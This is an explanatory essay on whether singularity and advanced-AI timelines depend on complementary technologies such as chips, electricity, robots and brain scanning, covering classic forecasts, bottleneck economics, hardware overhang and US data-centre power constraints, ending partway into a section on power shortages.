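# Do singularity timelines depend on which complementary technologies mature first, and how should forecasters weigh such dependencies?

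## What does a singularity forecast predict, and what is a complementary technology?

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence advances technology too fast for past trends to be a guide. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster progress and the "essential singularity" it seemed to be approaching. Many have since predicted when it will happen. These forecasters usually extrapolate progress in computers or AI, and write much less about the things AI depends on: chips, the electricity to run them, the factories that make them and, if AI is to change the physical world, machines that can move and build things.

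A complementary technology is one that another technology needs or that makes it more useful. Whether the late arrival of a complementary technology would postpone a singularity depends on what event the forecaster means by "singularity", and forecasters have meant rather different events.

### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil predicted

One of the earliest forecasts of this kind came from the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later concluded that technological progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 or sooner (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*).

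*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) made the argument from intelligent machines some sixty years after Adams. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote mainly about the inputs for the first machine, which he guessed would need a huge number of elements working in parallel. Simulating all of a person's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he doubted that anyone would spend more than about a hundred million pounds. He said little about what the explosion would need once it had begun, beyond remarking that a machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment. He thought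 it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described the singularity as the point at which existing models of the future stop working. He expected it to result from the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and listed four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware, and he based his date on the hardware trend, saying he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. But if the brain had far more computing power than most of his colleagues believed, he thought hardware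 progress could flatten in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex design work. There would then be very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. Vinge's forecast therefore depends on a complementary technology, the automation of chip design.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote of a period instead of a point. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, means a time of change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, as people merge with their technology. Growth rates stay finite on his account, however vertical the curve looks to those living through it. He gives more intermediate steps than Good or Vinge:

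- supercomputers with enough hardware to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020;
- brain scanning detailed enough to explain how every region of the brain works, and from it software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s;
- computers that pass the Turing test, which means that a judge cannot tell them from a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s.

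According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil dates the singularity itself to the mid-2040s. His forecast also covers physical production, since he expected nanotechnology-based devices of the 2020s to make almost any product from cheap raw materials.

These are three different events, and the arguments for them do not fit together well. Yudkowsky (2007), on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, sorted singularity thinking into three schools along roughly these lines and argued that their strong versions contradict one another. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human AI will not change the pace of progress. On Good's account, the pace jumps once machines do the designing, and on Vinge's, nobody can foresee what happens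 after that. One of these events could also happen without another. If AI took over the design of AI while human bodies, power grids and factories stayed much as they were, that would be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense but very different from the singularity Kurzweil describes.

### Three milestones and what each needs

The same ambiguity appears in the claim, now common among people who follow AI, that the world will have molecular nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft a few years after AI research runs without people. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, splits this claim in two. The first part is that AI systems will improve very quickly once they do the research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these systems could then build the technologies within a couple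 of years. This assumes that a shortage of skilled workers is the main obstacle, and Epoch AI considers this part of the claim almost unexamined. Three milestones keep the parts of the claim separate.

Research automation is the milestone at which AI can do the work of AI researchers without people. To reach it, an AI company needs chips and electricity to train models, run experiments and run the automated researchers, but comparatively little else from outside. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that software work is entirely virtual and that AI companies can generate the necessary training data from their own workflows.

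Cognitive automation is the milestone at which AI can do nearly all work that a person could do at a computer. It again requires chips and power, but it covers a far wider range of tasks, and much of the know-how lies outside the AI companies. Davidson and colleagues give the example of chip research, where specialists pass knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves little data to train on. Hardware experiments also have to take place in the physical world, where feedback is harder to automate.

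For modelling purposes, Epoch AI suggests assuming that a "drop-in remote worker" runs on the computing power of a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. One such system would show that the ability exists, but replacing ten million office workers would take millions of chips if each replacement worked at human speed and for human hours. A shortage of chips or power could therefore hold back most of the milestone's effects without preventing the milestone itself.

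Physical transformation is the milestone at which AI and robots expand industry and energy many times faster than people have. Only this milestone needs a large build-out of robots, mines and factories, since the other two rely on mines and chip factories that people already run and are extending at the usual pace. Davidson and colleagues write that fully automating chip production would require robots that mine the raw materials, transport them, build the factories and operate them. They expect this to come last, partly because robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

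Other authors use different milestones. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Such a population would have to control its own mines, factories and power stations, so this milestone is close to physical transformation, although it requires no minimum rate of growth. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence). A date for AGI under this definition depends on robotics only if the reader counts manual work as well as office work. "Transformative AI" is similarly ambiguous. It means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and forecasters disagree over whether cognitive automation would be enough for that.

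### Takeoff speed

Forecasters also disagree about how quickly AI will move from one stage to the next, which is usually called takeoff speed. The slides of *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly its effect on the world grows over the same period.

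Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, makes the capability sense measurable. He asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. A task counts as soon as AI is able to do it, whether or not any firm has adopted the system. Economic effect is harder to measure. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), but Epoch AI warns that it may be a poor proxy, because you can't tell from a growth rate whether a particular technology exists yet, and real GDP growth could even fall under full automation.

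The two speeds may differ widely, because the physical steps take longer than the digital ones. Davidson and colleagues put the time to train a new leading model at about three months. Better chip technology takes many months to have an effect, since manufacturers must fit it into their factories and then produce new chips. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, and from this they estimate that doubling the stock of chips would take about a year, though the number used in the largest training runs could double sooner if those runs received a bigger share. A new chip factory takes years. They acknowledge that AI might shorten all of these lags. But if the lags stay close to today's, AI could go from human level to far beyond it before the first factories it designed were finished.

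### Necessary inputs, replaceable inputs and accelerators

So a milestone can depend on a complementary technology, and the dependency can take more than one form.

An input is necessary if the milestone cannot happen without it. Chips are necessary for all three milestones. If everything else is ready, a one-year delay in chips delays the milestone by a year.

An input is replaceable if something else could do the same job. Data centres need electricity, for example, but either nuclear or gas plants can supply it. If the reactors are late, the owner pays more or loses some time, but the milestone has to wait only if the alternatives are late too. A forecaster who lists a narrow input such as nuclear power, instead of the electricity that is necessary, will therefore overstate the obstacles.

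Kurzweil is confident in smooth exponential growth because he thinks new technologies will keep replacing old ones. According to Fisher and Severini's summary, he grants that every technology eventually levels off. He argues that a successor then takes over and improves faster, so the whole series keeps accelerating. This works only if the successor is ready when the old technology levels off.

An accelerator brings the date forward, but without it the milestone still arrives on the date that the other inputs allow. Good mentions cryogenic components, whose low power consumption would be valuable in an ultraintelligent machine, though he does not make them a requirement. Another accelerator is close teamwork between people and computers, which he expected to produce feats by about 1980 that would encourage large grants for further work. A missing accelerator needs no substitute, unlike a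 replaceable input such as a nuclear plant, whose power some other plant would have to supply.

How important a technology is can depend on the milestone being forecast and on the route taken to reach it. Robots might speed up research automation a little, for example by handling laboratory hardware, but physical transformation is impossible without them. Better computer hardware is nearly necessary for three of the paths Vinge lists and much less so for the biological one, so a halt in hardware progress would undermine his dates without ruling out superhuman intelligence.

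### The elasticity of substitution

In practice, most inputs can replace one another up to a point. Economists measure how easily with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0.3, if one input becomes 10% more expensive relative to the other, users cut back on it by only about 3% relative to the other. Inputs with σ below 1 are called complements, which means the scarcer one limits output. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

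A standard formula shows what this does to output. With two inputs X₁ and X₂ of equal weight, output Y is

Y = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ = 1, the exponent ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, so the formula's limit as σ approaches 1, the square root of X₁ × X₂, replaces it.

Let X₁ be thinking work and X₂ be physical equipment. Both start at 1, so Y is also 1. Suppose AI raises X₁ to 10 while X₂ stays at 1. At σ = 0.3, ρ is about −2.33. Ten to that power is roughly 0.005, so the bracket comes to about 0.502, and raising this to the power 1/ρ, about −0.43, gives 1.34. Ten times as much thinking work has increased output by about a third. The table gives the same calculation for other values of σ and for a thousandfold increase in X₁.

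| σ | Output when X₁ rises tenfold | Output when X₁ rises a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 |

At σ = 0.3, the tenfold increase in X₁ brings output close to 1.35, the limit while equipment stays fixed. Equipment is then the bottleneck, the input whose shortage currently limits output. Doubling it, with X₁ still at 10, raises output from 1.34 to 2.67. At σ = 2, the same doubling raises output by a much smaller proportion, from 4.33 to 5.24.

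The formula can also be used to test whether an input is necessary. If X₂ is zero, output is zero when σ is 1 or below, however large X₁ is, but some output remains when σ is above 1. Growth models in which a few hard-to-replace tasks, or weak links, hold back the economy build on the same formula with a low σ.

Equal weights and a fixed σ are both simplifications, but the fixed σ is more doubtful because substitution usually takes time. A data centre that loses its grid connection may have no replacement within a week, so over that period σ between grid power and on-site generation is close to zero. Over three years, the owner can install gas turbines, and σ may be well above 1.

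## Does it matter which technology matures first?

If each technology has a fixed date on which it will be ready, a milestone that needs several of them comes when the last one is ready, and the order of the earlier ones does not affect the date. Order matters when a technology that matures early speeds up work on another, or when companies keep building up a stock of it until the others are ready.

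### Fixed dates and slack

In a hypothetical case, the AI software for cognitive automation is ready in 2031, the electricity to train and run it in 2029, and capable robots in 2036. Cognitive automation needs only the software and electricity, so it comes in 2031, while physical transformation also needs the robots and comes in 2036.

In project planning, slack is the time a task can slip without delaying the whole project. Power has two years of slack for cognitive automation and seven for physical transformation, so a one-year slip in power, to 2030, delays neither. A four-year slip delays cognitive automation by two years, to 2033, but physical transformation stays in 2036 because robots still come last.

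When any one of several technologies could meet a need, the first to arrive determines when it is met. Suppose gas turbines could supply the power in 2029 and nuclear reactors could supply it in 2034. If the turbines are delayed until 2033, so is the power. But the reactors would supply it by 2034 however late the turbines are, so turbine delays can't set cognitive automation back by more than three years.

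Most real cases mix the two rules. *Hardware and software* (2024) models economic growth this way. Production needs hardware to do the physical work and software to direct it, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. Within each group, the components can replace one another, as when machines take over from muscle or computer programs from human thinking. A forecaster would take the earliest date within each group, then the later of those two dates.

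So far, the robots have arrived in 2036 regardless of when AI did. Now suppose that once cognitive automation arrives, AI does the remaining robot work 2.5 times faster than people would have. It arrives in 2031, when five years of work remain at the human pace. AI finishes that work in two years, so the robots arrive in 2033. If power is delayed by four years, AI can't start on the robots until 2033. By then people have done two more years of the work, and AI finishes the remaining three years' worth in 1.2 years, so the robots arrive in 2034.

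| Delay in power | Cognitive automation | Physical transformation without AI's help | Physical transformation with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2031 | 2036 | 2033 |
| One year | 2031 | 2036 | 2033 |
| Four years | 2033 | 2036 | about 2034.2 |

The four-year slip, which had no effect on physical transformation before, now delays it by 1.2 years. Power's slack for that milestone has shrunk from seven years to two, because any delay to cognitive automation also delays AI's help with robots. Each year of delay to cognitive automation delays physical transformation by 1 − 1/2.5, or 0.6 years. If AI made the robot work go ten times faster, that figure would be 0.9 years. The more a forecaster expects AI to speed up everything after it, the more weight they should give to the inputs to AI itself, even in a forecast about factories and robots.

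The example treats the dates as certain, but real dates are uncertain and may slip together. It also assumes that AI can speed up all of the remaining robot work. If one of the five years were spent on factory construction that AI could not speed up, the robots would arrive in 2033.6 instead of 2033, even if power were not delayed.

### Hardware overhang

The order in which technologies mature can also affect how abruptly things change once the last one is ready. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an argument made by Vinge and others that human-level AI should arrive before 2060. They argue that computers with more processing power than a human brain will be cheap within several decades, and that programmers will then probably need less than two decades to write software with human-level abilities.

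The weak step is from hardware to software. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of a talk he gave with Shulman, reports that better hardware had helped AI in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that software improvements often produced bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspected a serial bottleneck, meaning work that has to happen one step after another. The necessary ideas are rare, and researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before moving on, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten.

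This leads to two different forecasts. In a hardware-limited singularity, the software is ready as soon as anyone can afford a big enough computer. The first human-level AI then uses nearly all the computing power its makers can pay for, so they can run few copies of it. Its further growth depends on the supply of new hardware, so takeoff, the move from human-level ability to far beyond it, is gradual. In a software-limited singularity, hardware passed the necessary level years before the software was finished and kept improving. The makers then have far more computing power available than one copy needs, a surplus called the hardware overhang. They can use it at once to run many copies, or larger or faster versions, so takeoff may be abrupt. Salamon (2011) likewise argues that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware by the time it is ready to run AI much faster than human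 thought.

Suppose installed computing power doubles every year and could run 1,000 copies of a human-level AI in 2031. If the software is ready that year, 1,000 copies can run at first. If it is ready in 2035 and each copy still needs the same computing power, 16,000 copies can run at first.

The later start is more abrupt, but it does not put AI further ahead. If the software were ready in 2031, hardware growth alone would also produce 16,000 copies by 2035, and the earlier copies would already have done up to four years of work. In the late case, people lose the time to notice and prepare. Sandberg worried that most societies would be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough after years of disappointing results, that there would be little time to make the systems safe, and that developers would have strong incentives to cut corners to be first.

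The same delay can therefore have different consequences depending on its cause. In the invented case, cognitive automation might come in 2033 because the software was two years late. If computing power kept doubling in the meantime, there would be four times as much to run the software on. If the electricity supply was late instead, the first copies would have to run on whatever power stations had been connected, and the number of copies would rise as more stations were added.

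Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly smooth singularity, and pessimists a late and sharp one. He found it hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth. His conclusion seems too strong, because it assumes that hardware keeps improving at its old pace and that only software can be late. If computing power grew by 10% a year instead of doubling, a four-year wait for software would add only about 46% to the number of copies. And if human-level AI needed far more computing power than people expected, hardware would cause the delay and there would be no overhang.

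### How far today's AI fits the picture

It is unclear whether human-level hardware already exists. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017, last updated in 2020) gives a 30% chance that machines can already perform as many computations per second as a human brain at a similar cost, a 45% chance that they will first do so by 2040, and a 25% chance that it will take longer. AI Impacts is not confident in any of these figures.

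A more basic difficulty in applying the 2010 argument to today's AI is that hardware and software no longer progress separately, if they ever did. Developers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, and they train each new model on a great many chips, so software progress depends on computing power. This makes a long, hidden overhang less likely than it looked in 2010. If chips were plentiful, some company would use them to train a larger model, and people would probably see abilities improve well before they reached human level.

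On the other hand, training a modern AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, which leaves a surplus when training ends. Under Epoch AI's modelling assumption that a drop-in remote worker runs on one H100 chip, a company that trained the system on 100,000 H100s could then use them to run 100,000 remote workers. In Sandberg's hardware-limited case, by contrast, running even a few copies takes nearly all the computing power the developers can afford. With today's methods, a shortage of chips could determine when the system arrives, as in that case, but many copies could still run from the first day, as in the software-limited case.

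Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that shortly after AI research is automated, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated AI researchers than there are leading human ones today. It is less certain how much faster progress would become, because these automated researchers would need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that there is a good chance a shortage of chips would have little effect until late in the process, but this judgement depends on disputed models of self-improvement.

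### Technology coupling

In the invented case, AI speeds up the development of robots, but people could also have developed them without it. Some technologies are more closely connected. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term technology coupling for cases where two technologies are predictably related in timing, and developing one tends strongly to lead to the other. The first may be a necessary step towards the second, or the second may be such an obvious application of the first that somebody is bound to develop it.

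Bostrom asked which technologies people should try to speed up. There is little point in accelerating a desirable technology if a dangerous one has to come before it or will immediately follow it. His main example was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave essentially like the original.

Emulation is a useful case for forecasters too, because it has a published list of prerequisites. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap after a workshop in Oxford the year before. They wrote that emulation requires three main capabilities:

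- scanning, which has to capture the structure of an entire brain, at a resolution that the workshop put at about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres;
- interpretation, which turns the images into a model by tracing the cells, finding the connections between them and estimating how each one behaves;
- simulation, which means running that model on a computer with enough memory and processing power.

All three are necessary, so the last one to mature determines the date. Sandberg and Bostrom gave dates only for the computers, by extending trends in price and performance. The table shows the earliest year they thought a million dollars would buy enough memory or processing power for a human brain. It covers the three levels of detail that most workshop participants considered sufficient. A spiking network includes only how neurons fire and how their connections change. Electrophysiology adds electrical states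 such as voltages and ion channels, and the metabolome adds the concentrations of chemicals in the cells.

| Level of detail | Memory | Processing, supercomputer trend | Processing, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |

Processing power is never ready before memory, so it sets the date for simulation. A project with a billion dollars could have enough processing power 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the other. But the choice of trend changes the electrophysiology date by 35 years, and the level of detail matters almost as much. The projections also date from 2008, and Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation, has set up a group to revise the roadmap.

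Progress in scanning and interpretation is harder to predict than progress in computing because these fields have less support. A mass market pays for better computers regardless of any interest in brain emulation, while only a few researchers work on identifying cell types and connections automatically. Sandberg and Bostrom note that extra funding can fairly easily buy more scanning machines or computers, but does less to fill gaps in the understanding of neurons. Emulation also requires that there be some level of detail below which a model can ignore what happens in the brain. If there is no such level, emulation may never be feasible, however good scanners and computers become.

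The roadmap also gives reason to doubt that each prerequisite has its own fixed date. Sandberg and Bostrom found few cases where one capability had to be complete before work on another could begin, so researchers can work on all of them at once. But slow progress in one area can reduce demand and funding for the others. In the invented case, a delay in power did not change the software date, but a delay in scanning might well delay interpretation too.

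*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes Bostrom's point that the order in which the three technologies needed for brain emulation mature also affects how much warning people would get. If computing power matures last, researchers could emulate animals well before humans. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, and on the roadmap's trends researchers could emulate one 11 to 19 years before a person. But if interpretation matures last, computers big enough for a human brain may already exist when the method first works on a mouse, and the gap could be much shorter. Sandberg had recommended early work on emulation to get a gradual transition limited by hardware, but he admitted that this would fail if the neuroscience got stuck, since a hardware overhang would then build up for emulations as well.

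Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, thought brain emulation was unusually likely to bring a sudden jump in ability because people would be copying a finished technology instead of designing it step by step. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), she compared it to picking the lock on a store of advanced nanotechnology, where better lockpicks achieve nothing visible until the door opens. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the same discussion that there is a continuum between learning useful principles from brains and copying them in detail. He agreed that emulation could produce a big jump, but thought it more likely that lessons from the brain would speed up AI before a complete emulation was cheap enough to matter.

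Bostrom hesitated to promote emulation because research on it might lead first to neuromorphic AI, which borrows loosely from the brain without reproducing any particular one. According to Daniel Eth's comparison of the routes to human-level AI, Bostrom considered this one the least safe, partly because such a system would be messier than one designed from the ground up. Neuromorphic AI does not need a complete scan or a faithful model of every cell, so it could arrive while emulation still lacked one of its three prerequisites. A forecaster who waited for the last prerequisite would get the date of emulation right but could still miss the earlier arrival of human-level AI.

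## Can electricity supply delay advanced AI?

In the hypothetical example with software, power and robots, a four-year delay in power delayed cognitive automation by two years. The likelihood of such a delay depends on how much electricity AI companies will want and how soon suppliers can provide it. Most people who have studied this agree that demand is growing very fast, but they disagree sharply about whether supply can keep up.

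### From chips to gigawatts

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips that work more or less around the clock. A data centre therefore needs enough power, measured in watts, to meet its full demand at any hour. A supply that provides enough energy over a year may still fall short at some hours.

Chips use about 40% of an AI data centre's power, according to *AI energy use*, a collection of Epoch AI's measurements. The rest goes to cooling, networking and other equipment. At that share, a million processors that draw 1 kilowatt each need 1 gigawatt (GW), and the whole site needs 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 GW.

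The Electric Power Research Institute's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which includes forecasts by Epoch AI, reaches nearly the same figure by a different method. It estimates that other server equipment roughly doubles the power the chips draw, and that loads outside the servers add another 10–30%. A million such processors would then draw 2.2 to 2.6 GW. Meta plans 1.7 GW for the first phase of a new data centre, about as much as Seattle uses at its peak, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

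The power needed for a training run depends on how much computation it takes, how efficient the chips are and how long the developer is willing to wait. In terms of yearly growth factors,

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration).

EPRI finds that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. It assumes that efficiency will improve by 33–52% a year and that training runs will get 10–20% longer each year. At the midpoints of these ranges, the power they need would grow by 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year. Power grew more slowly in the past, at 2.2-fold a year, because training runs were lengthening by 25–50% a year. EPRI doubts that runs can keep lengthening that fast. Many already last about 100 days, and a run that takes more than 14 or 15 months would do worse than one that started later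 with better chips and algorithms.

In early 2025, the largest training runs drew about 100–150 megawatts. EPRI forecasts that they will draw 1–2 gigawatts (GW) by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. The largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 GW. EPRI extended trends in demand without modeling supply, and it says it is unclear whether 10 GW training runs will be feasible by 2030.

### How fast demand is growing

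Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. In September 2026, it reported that the capacity of the largest single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The power used by the largest training runs has grown at a similar rate.

Projections have risen as well. In August 2025, EPRI expected US AI data centres to have more than 50 GW of capacity by 2030. Less than a year later, Ostrovsky wrote that their demand could reach 100 GW by then if the trend continues. All of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

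Better chips offset part of this growth. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year, and that of a broader set of chips by 26%. At 40% a year, a company that kept replacing its chips could double its computing power about every two years without using more electricity. So even if the company could get no new power, its computing power would keep growing, though more slowly, as long as it could still buy new chips.

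News reports sometimes make the gap between supply and demand look larger than it is. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) covers a report by the insurance broker Howden, which found that data centres' power demand has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and the grid by 2%. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports this as demand being ten times supply, but the figures compare growth rates. Data centres accounted for about 5% of total demand in 2025, so 19% growth adds about 1% to the total each year, half of what the grid adds. If both rates continued, data centres would add more demand each year than the grid adds supply from about 2030. AI's demand is growing much faster than 19% a year, so this could happen sooner.

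### Why new power takes years

Before a grid operator connects a new power plant or a very large customer, it simulates power flow at peak load to find which lines and substations would overload. The applicant then decides whether to proceed, given what the upgrades would cost. If it does, the operator plans the physical connection, the two sides sign an agreement, and the utility builds the upgrades. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), the median US power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

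Much of the delay comes from how the queue works. Grid operators take applications in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for a place, so developers apply early and file many requests, sometimes for the same project in several locations. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal may force the operator to repeat later studies, because they assumed upgrades that nobody will now build.

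Data centres wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, they wait up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Equipment is slow to arrive too. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that the wait for transformers, which grid connections need to change the voltage, has risen from 24–30 months before the AI build-out to four or five years. It also reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. A US buyer of a new large gas turbine waits roughly six years, according to Legal 500's *The Juice Is Worth The (Mechanical) Squeeze* (2026). Projects also face a shortage of skilled workers, according to Martucci's *The data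 center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026).

Local opposition can stop a project that has everything else it needs. By May 2026, local and state politicians in the US had proposed at least 86 local moratoriums and 18 state bills, according to Bloom Energy figures in ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*. Bloom sells on-site power systems, so it benefits when customers doubt that the grid can supply them.

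### Is energy short, or only connections?

*Works in Progress* argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres and that the difficulty is getting it to them. Companies build grids to meet a few hours of peak demand each year, and much of the equipment is idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused half the time.

CSIS also sees a shortage of power plants at peak hours. Nominal US generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW. But solar and wind farms, which may produce little when demand is highest, have replaced coal plants. PJM, the largest US grid operator, counts on 84% of a coal plant's capacity at such times and only 13% of a solar farm's. After adjusting for this difference, CSIS finds that total capacity has stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen.

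Both accounts can be right, since a grid may have plenty of energy over the year and very little to spare on a hot evening. How long a shortage might last depends on which kind it is. Faster studies and better queue rules could relieve a shortage of connections without any new power plants. If capacity at peak hours is short, someone has to build plants or batteries, or persuade customers to use less at those times.

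Large customers waiting to join Texas's main grid had requested 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 474 GW by June 2026, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. Data centres made up about 90% of the 474 GW. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an article for the technology investor Andreessen Horowitz, describes how the state first told data centres to pay for their own grid upgrades and then froze all new permits. By August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, who had courted data centres, had paused new projects pending a review. McEntush gives the coming election as one reason. Another is that planners cannot tell which projects are real and do not want households to pay for upgrades that nobody will use.

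The 474 GW figure is a poor guide to real demand. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at Berkeley, said developers routinely file duplicate requests to see where power becomes available first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). He recalled that forecasters in the late 1990s badly overestimated how much electricity the internet would need, because computing became far more efficient than they expected. Even so, he thinks utilities cannot get enough equipment to meet real demand in the near term.

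### The case that supply will keep up

Anson Ho and three colleagues called power "less of a bottleneck than you think" in the subtitle of their December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, thinks US supply will probably keep up, mainly because electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. An operator that can afford the chips can probably afford the power, even at a high price.

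By a rough calculation, a data centre's chips cost more than five times as much per year as its electricity. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the cost of a 1 GW data centre at about $10 billion for the facility and $20 billion for the chips. If the chips last four years, they cost $5 billion a year. Running the site at full power all year takes 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $0.9 billion at $100 per megawatt-hour. The $100 price is at the top of the range that new gas plants in Texas need to be profitable, according to Wood Mackenzie figures cited in ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*.

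Now suppose the owner already has the chips and could switch them on a year earlier by paying double for electricity. The extra power would cost about $3.5 billion over four years, while leaving the chips idle for a year would waste $5 billion of their value, so paying double is the better choice.

On-site gas plants are the fastest way to buy power for a data centre. Their electricity is called behind-the-meter power because it does not pass through the public grid. When xAI opened its data centre in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid. According to *Works in Progress*, it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines instead of waiting for an upgrade. Ostrovsky cites the company for bringing a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked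 in nearby neighbourhoods.

Buyers who can't get a large turbine may be able to use other generators. In late September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion, including engineering and construction, to take over another company's order for gas-fired Caterpillar generators with up to 1.7 GW of output. Legal 500 reports that delivery should take no more than two years, compared with six for a large turbine. The price comes to $2 billion per gigawatt, or about 7% of *Asterisk*'s estimate for the building and chips.

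Solar farms are quick to build, but they produce nothing at night. If panels in a sunny place average a fifth of their maximum output, a 1 GW data centre needs about 5 GW of panels and enough batteries to run until morning. Ostrovsky notes that today's battery systems run down after a few hours. Developers installed a record 30 GW of solar in the US in 2024, according to CSIS. At the same average output, that would run about 6 GW of data centres. Solar works better alongside gas, because the gas plant can burn less fuel by day and still run the site at night.

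A data centre can also get a connection sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain. Ostrovsky writes that if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, the US grid could free up 76 GW of capacity. That cut equals about 22 hours of use at full power. Texas has approved a 760-megawatt data centre beside a gas plant, provided it can reduce its demand or switch to backup power within 30 minutes. Ostrovsky admits that data centres would already be doing this widely if it were easy.

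Finally, developers can spread a training run over several sites. Each site then needs a much smaller power connection, although the run's total power needs do not fall. Google has already trained its Gemini models in more than one metropolitan area, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model, so they need fast fibre-optic links, and longer distances make training less efficient.

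### The case for a shortage

CSIS wrote that electricity was the binding constraint on US computing power in early 2025, and that the largest cloud companies could not get enough of it even for the chips they already had. In *Powering AI*, Webster and Willey (2026) also describe electricity as an existing bottleneck and warn that a shortage could slow or derail American plans for AI.

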